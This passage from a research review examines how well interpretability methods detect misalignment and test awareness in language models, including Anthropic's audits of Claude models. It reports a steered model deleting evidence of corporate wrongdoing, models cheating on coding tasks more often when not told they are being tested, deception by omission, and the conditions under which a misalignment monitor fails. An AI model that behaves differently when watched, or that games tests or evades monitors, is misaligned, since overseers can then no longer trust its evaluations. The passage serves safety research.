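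The monitor is much weaker as a warning, with a median lead of zero steps. This is unsurprising, because the researchers trained it to estimate how misaligned a model is now, not how misaligned it will become. Its five false alarms count less against it because they all occurred in runs that later became dangerous. The 12 runs that stayed safe had none, but a monitor with a true false-alarm rate of 22 per cent per run would still have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 12 runs without one.

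The researchers also ran a good control to check whether the monitor responds to any large change. They trained models on questions about extreme sports, paired with either dangerous or sensible answers. In Meta's LLaMA, training on sensible answers moved the activations 72 per cent as far as training on dangerous ones, but the monitor predicted only 21 per cent as much misalignment.

The monitor was less reliable in unfamiliar conditions. In the main experiments, the researchers trained only a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights, the monitor missed about 22 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. On a previously unseen 14-billion-parameter version of the Qwen model, it missed every one, although refitting it on that model cut the miss rate to 16.4 per cent. It also failed on models that were misaligned before fine-tuning began, and refitting didn't solve that problem.

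Any monitor of this kind might have a related weakness. According to *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026), a model represents the same trait differently depending on the persona it has adopted. Researchers normally measure trait directions while the model is acting as its usual assistant. If misalignment involves a change of persona, those directions may become less accurate just when the developer needs them.

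The monitor also depends on having known examples of misalignment to fit it on. When the researchers removed the harmful-advice and extreme-sports datasets from the fitting data, the monitor missed 68 per cent of dangerous checkpoints. Nobody had such examples before Betley and colleagues published their discovery, so nobody could have fitted such a monitor earlier. Finding persona features also required known examples, because OpenAI's researchers found them by comparing the original model with models they already knew to be misaligned.

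A signal may exist even before fine-tuning begins. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning. These activations could predict differences in alignment scores after the fine-tuning. This might help a developer guess which questions a model will answer badly, but to fit the predictor, researchers need scores from models they have already fine-tuned.

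### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The second candidate is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. It is directly relevant to the concern in the 2021 agenda about models that behave differently when observed.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), published with the model, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier language model's internals. The audit concentrated on evaluation awareness because, during training, the model had written more often that it was being tested, and internal features related to that idea had grown stronger. Anthropic doesn't say which change it noticed first.

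However, researchers could already see signs of this in transcripts, because earlier models had also remarked on being tested. In tests by the UK's AISI, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 spontaneously commented on being tested 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. The non-profit Apollo Research, using its own scenarios, found clear references to testing in 58 per cent of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 22 per cent for Opus 4.1. Neither organisation needed access to the model's activations to obtain these figures.

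AISI also asked the model directly whether particular situations were tests or real use, and the model did about as well as its predecessors. Anthropic therefore suspects that the model had this ability near the start of post-training (the stages after pretraining) and later became more inclined to act on it. If so, the internal features tracked how prominent an existing ability had become.

To find the features, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one version of the model and compared an early post-training version with the final one. On several sets of scenarios designed to tempt a model into misconduct, the features whose activation rose most included "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text". In one set, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, before the model had written anything. The rise there, which the transcripts alone could not have shown, therefore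 couldn't have come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

The same lists also show how much depends on interpretation. The ten features with the largest rises included ones for colons in a common data format, fragments of words and JavaScript code. No feature was labelled "evaluation awareness". Researchers already interested in the subject picked out the relevant features and relabelled them by hand. They might have overlooked the features of a new disposition that nobody suspected.

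Anthropic also found the change using outputs alone. It exaggerated the difference between two models' raw token scores:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If a token scores 2 in the new model and 1 in the old one, it scores 3 in the exaggerated model when α is 1. With Sonnet 4.5 as the new model and Sonnet 4 as the old one, the exaggerated model's outputs mentioned testing more often than Sonnet 4.5's, including in some cases where Sonnet 4.5's had not mentioned it.

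### Suppressing the features

The internal work contributed most when Anthropic altered the features to see whether behaviour changed. Anthropic used 100 scenarios in which the unaltered model mentioned testing more than 80 per cent of the time and never misbehaved. In one, the model worked for a company that had been sharing proprietary techniques with students, and a maintenance window gave the model a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan. The unaltered model refused, without mentioning a test. When Anthropic suppressed a direction that distinguishes testing from ordinary conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

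Suppressing any of the chosen directions made Sonnet 4.5 mention testing less. Suppressing some of them also raised its rate of misconduct, to at most 8 or 9 per cent, but for most directions the rate was between 1 and 5 per cent or stayed at zero. Suppressing ten random features of the same strength produced no misconduct, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the increase. Still, Sonnet 4's normal rate on these scenarios was about 11 per cent, higher than Sonnet 4.5's in any of these conditions.

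The effect varied a good deal between scenarios. It was only a few per cent in tests for research sabotage, and absent in tests involving financial crime. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive, and in some conditions it behaved worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that awareness of testing explains some, but not all, of the model's good behaviour. It found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suggests that recognising a test may simply make ethical principles more prominent.

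These results show that the features can affect behaviour, but the features were poor at predicting it. Anthropic used the earlier version to generate ten responses to each scenario and excluded those that mentioned testing. Among the rest, the features predicted which responses would be misaligned only slightly better than chance.

### Later models

Behavioural evidence still prompted much of the research into model internals. For example, Anthropic noticed deception by omission during evaluations of Claude Opus 4.5, then used interpretability to investigate it.

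The number of remarks a model writes about being tested is an imperfect measure of its awareness of tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the material on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30 per cent more such remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals and a change in how the model phrased them than to any large change in its reasoning about tests. An internal measure could help distinguish a change in wording from a change in the model's recognition of tests.

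In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on testing significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations also seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour.

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic published a score for how strongly awareness of being tested shaped the model's behaviour. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge rates this influence from 1 to 10. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. The score combines internal and behavioural evidence, since the investigator works from both the activations and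 the transcript. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

Within two days of the release, an outsider published a rough estimate of how much being told about a test changes a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a programming task that tempts models to cheat, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with extra safeguards, cheated 34 per cent of the time without the line and 7 per cent with it. For Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. The effect of the line therefore grew from 4 percentage points to 27, while Anthropic's internal score rose by 8 points between the corresponding Mythos models. The two measures aren't directly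 comparable, and peralice calls the result very tentative, but the behavioural experiment directly measured an effect that the internal score left unclear.

### New skills in recent assessments

The announcements and system cards of late 2026 continue the pattern of the eight discoveries described earlier, and there still seems to be no public report of a new skill being found by inspecting a model's internals before behavioural tests showed it. The new achievements in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) come from pre-release testing and include solving two open problems in black-hole physics and putting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. In September, Anthropic judged the biological, cyber and AI-research skills of Claude Opus 5.5 from its evaluation results, with outside testing to support the judgement on AI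 research.

Anthropic's view of alignment risk changed because of models' behaviour. In its September assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low" and attributed the change to recently disclosed incidents involving models' conduct in cybersecurity evaluations.

Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly. Anthropic was more hopeful in the Sonnet 4.5 system card, which recommended making audits of model internals standard in safety evaluations before release.
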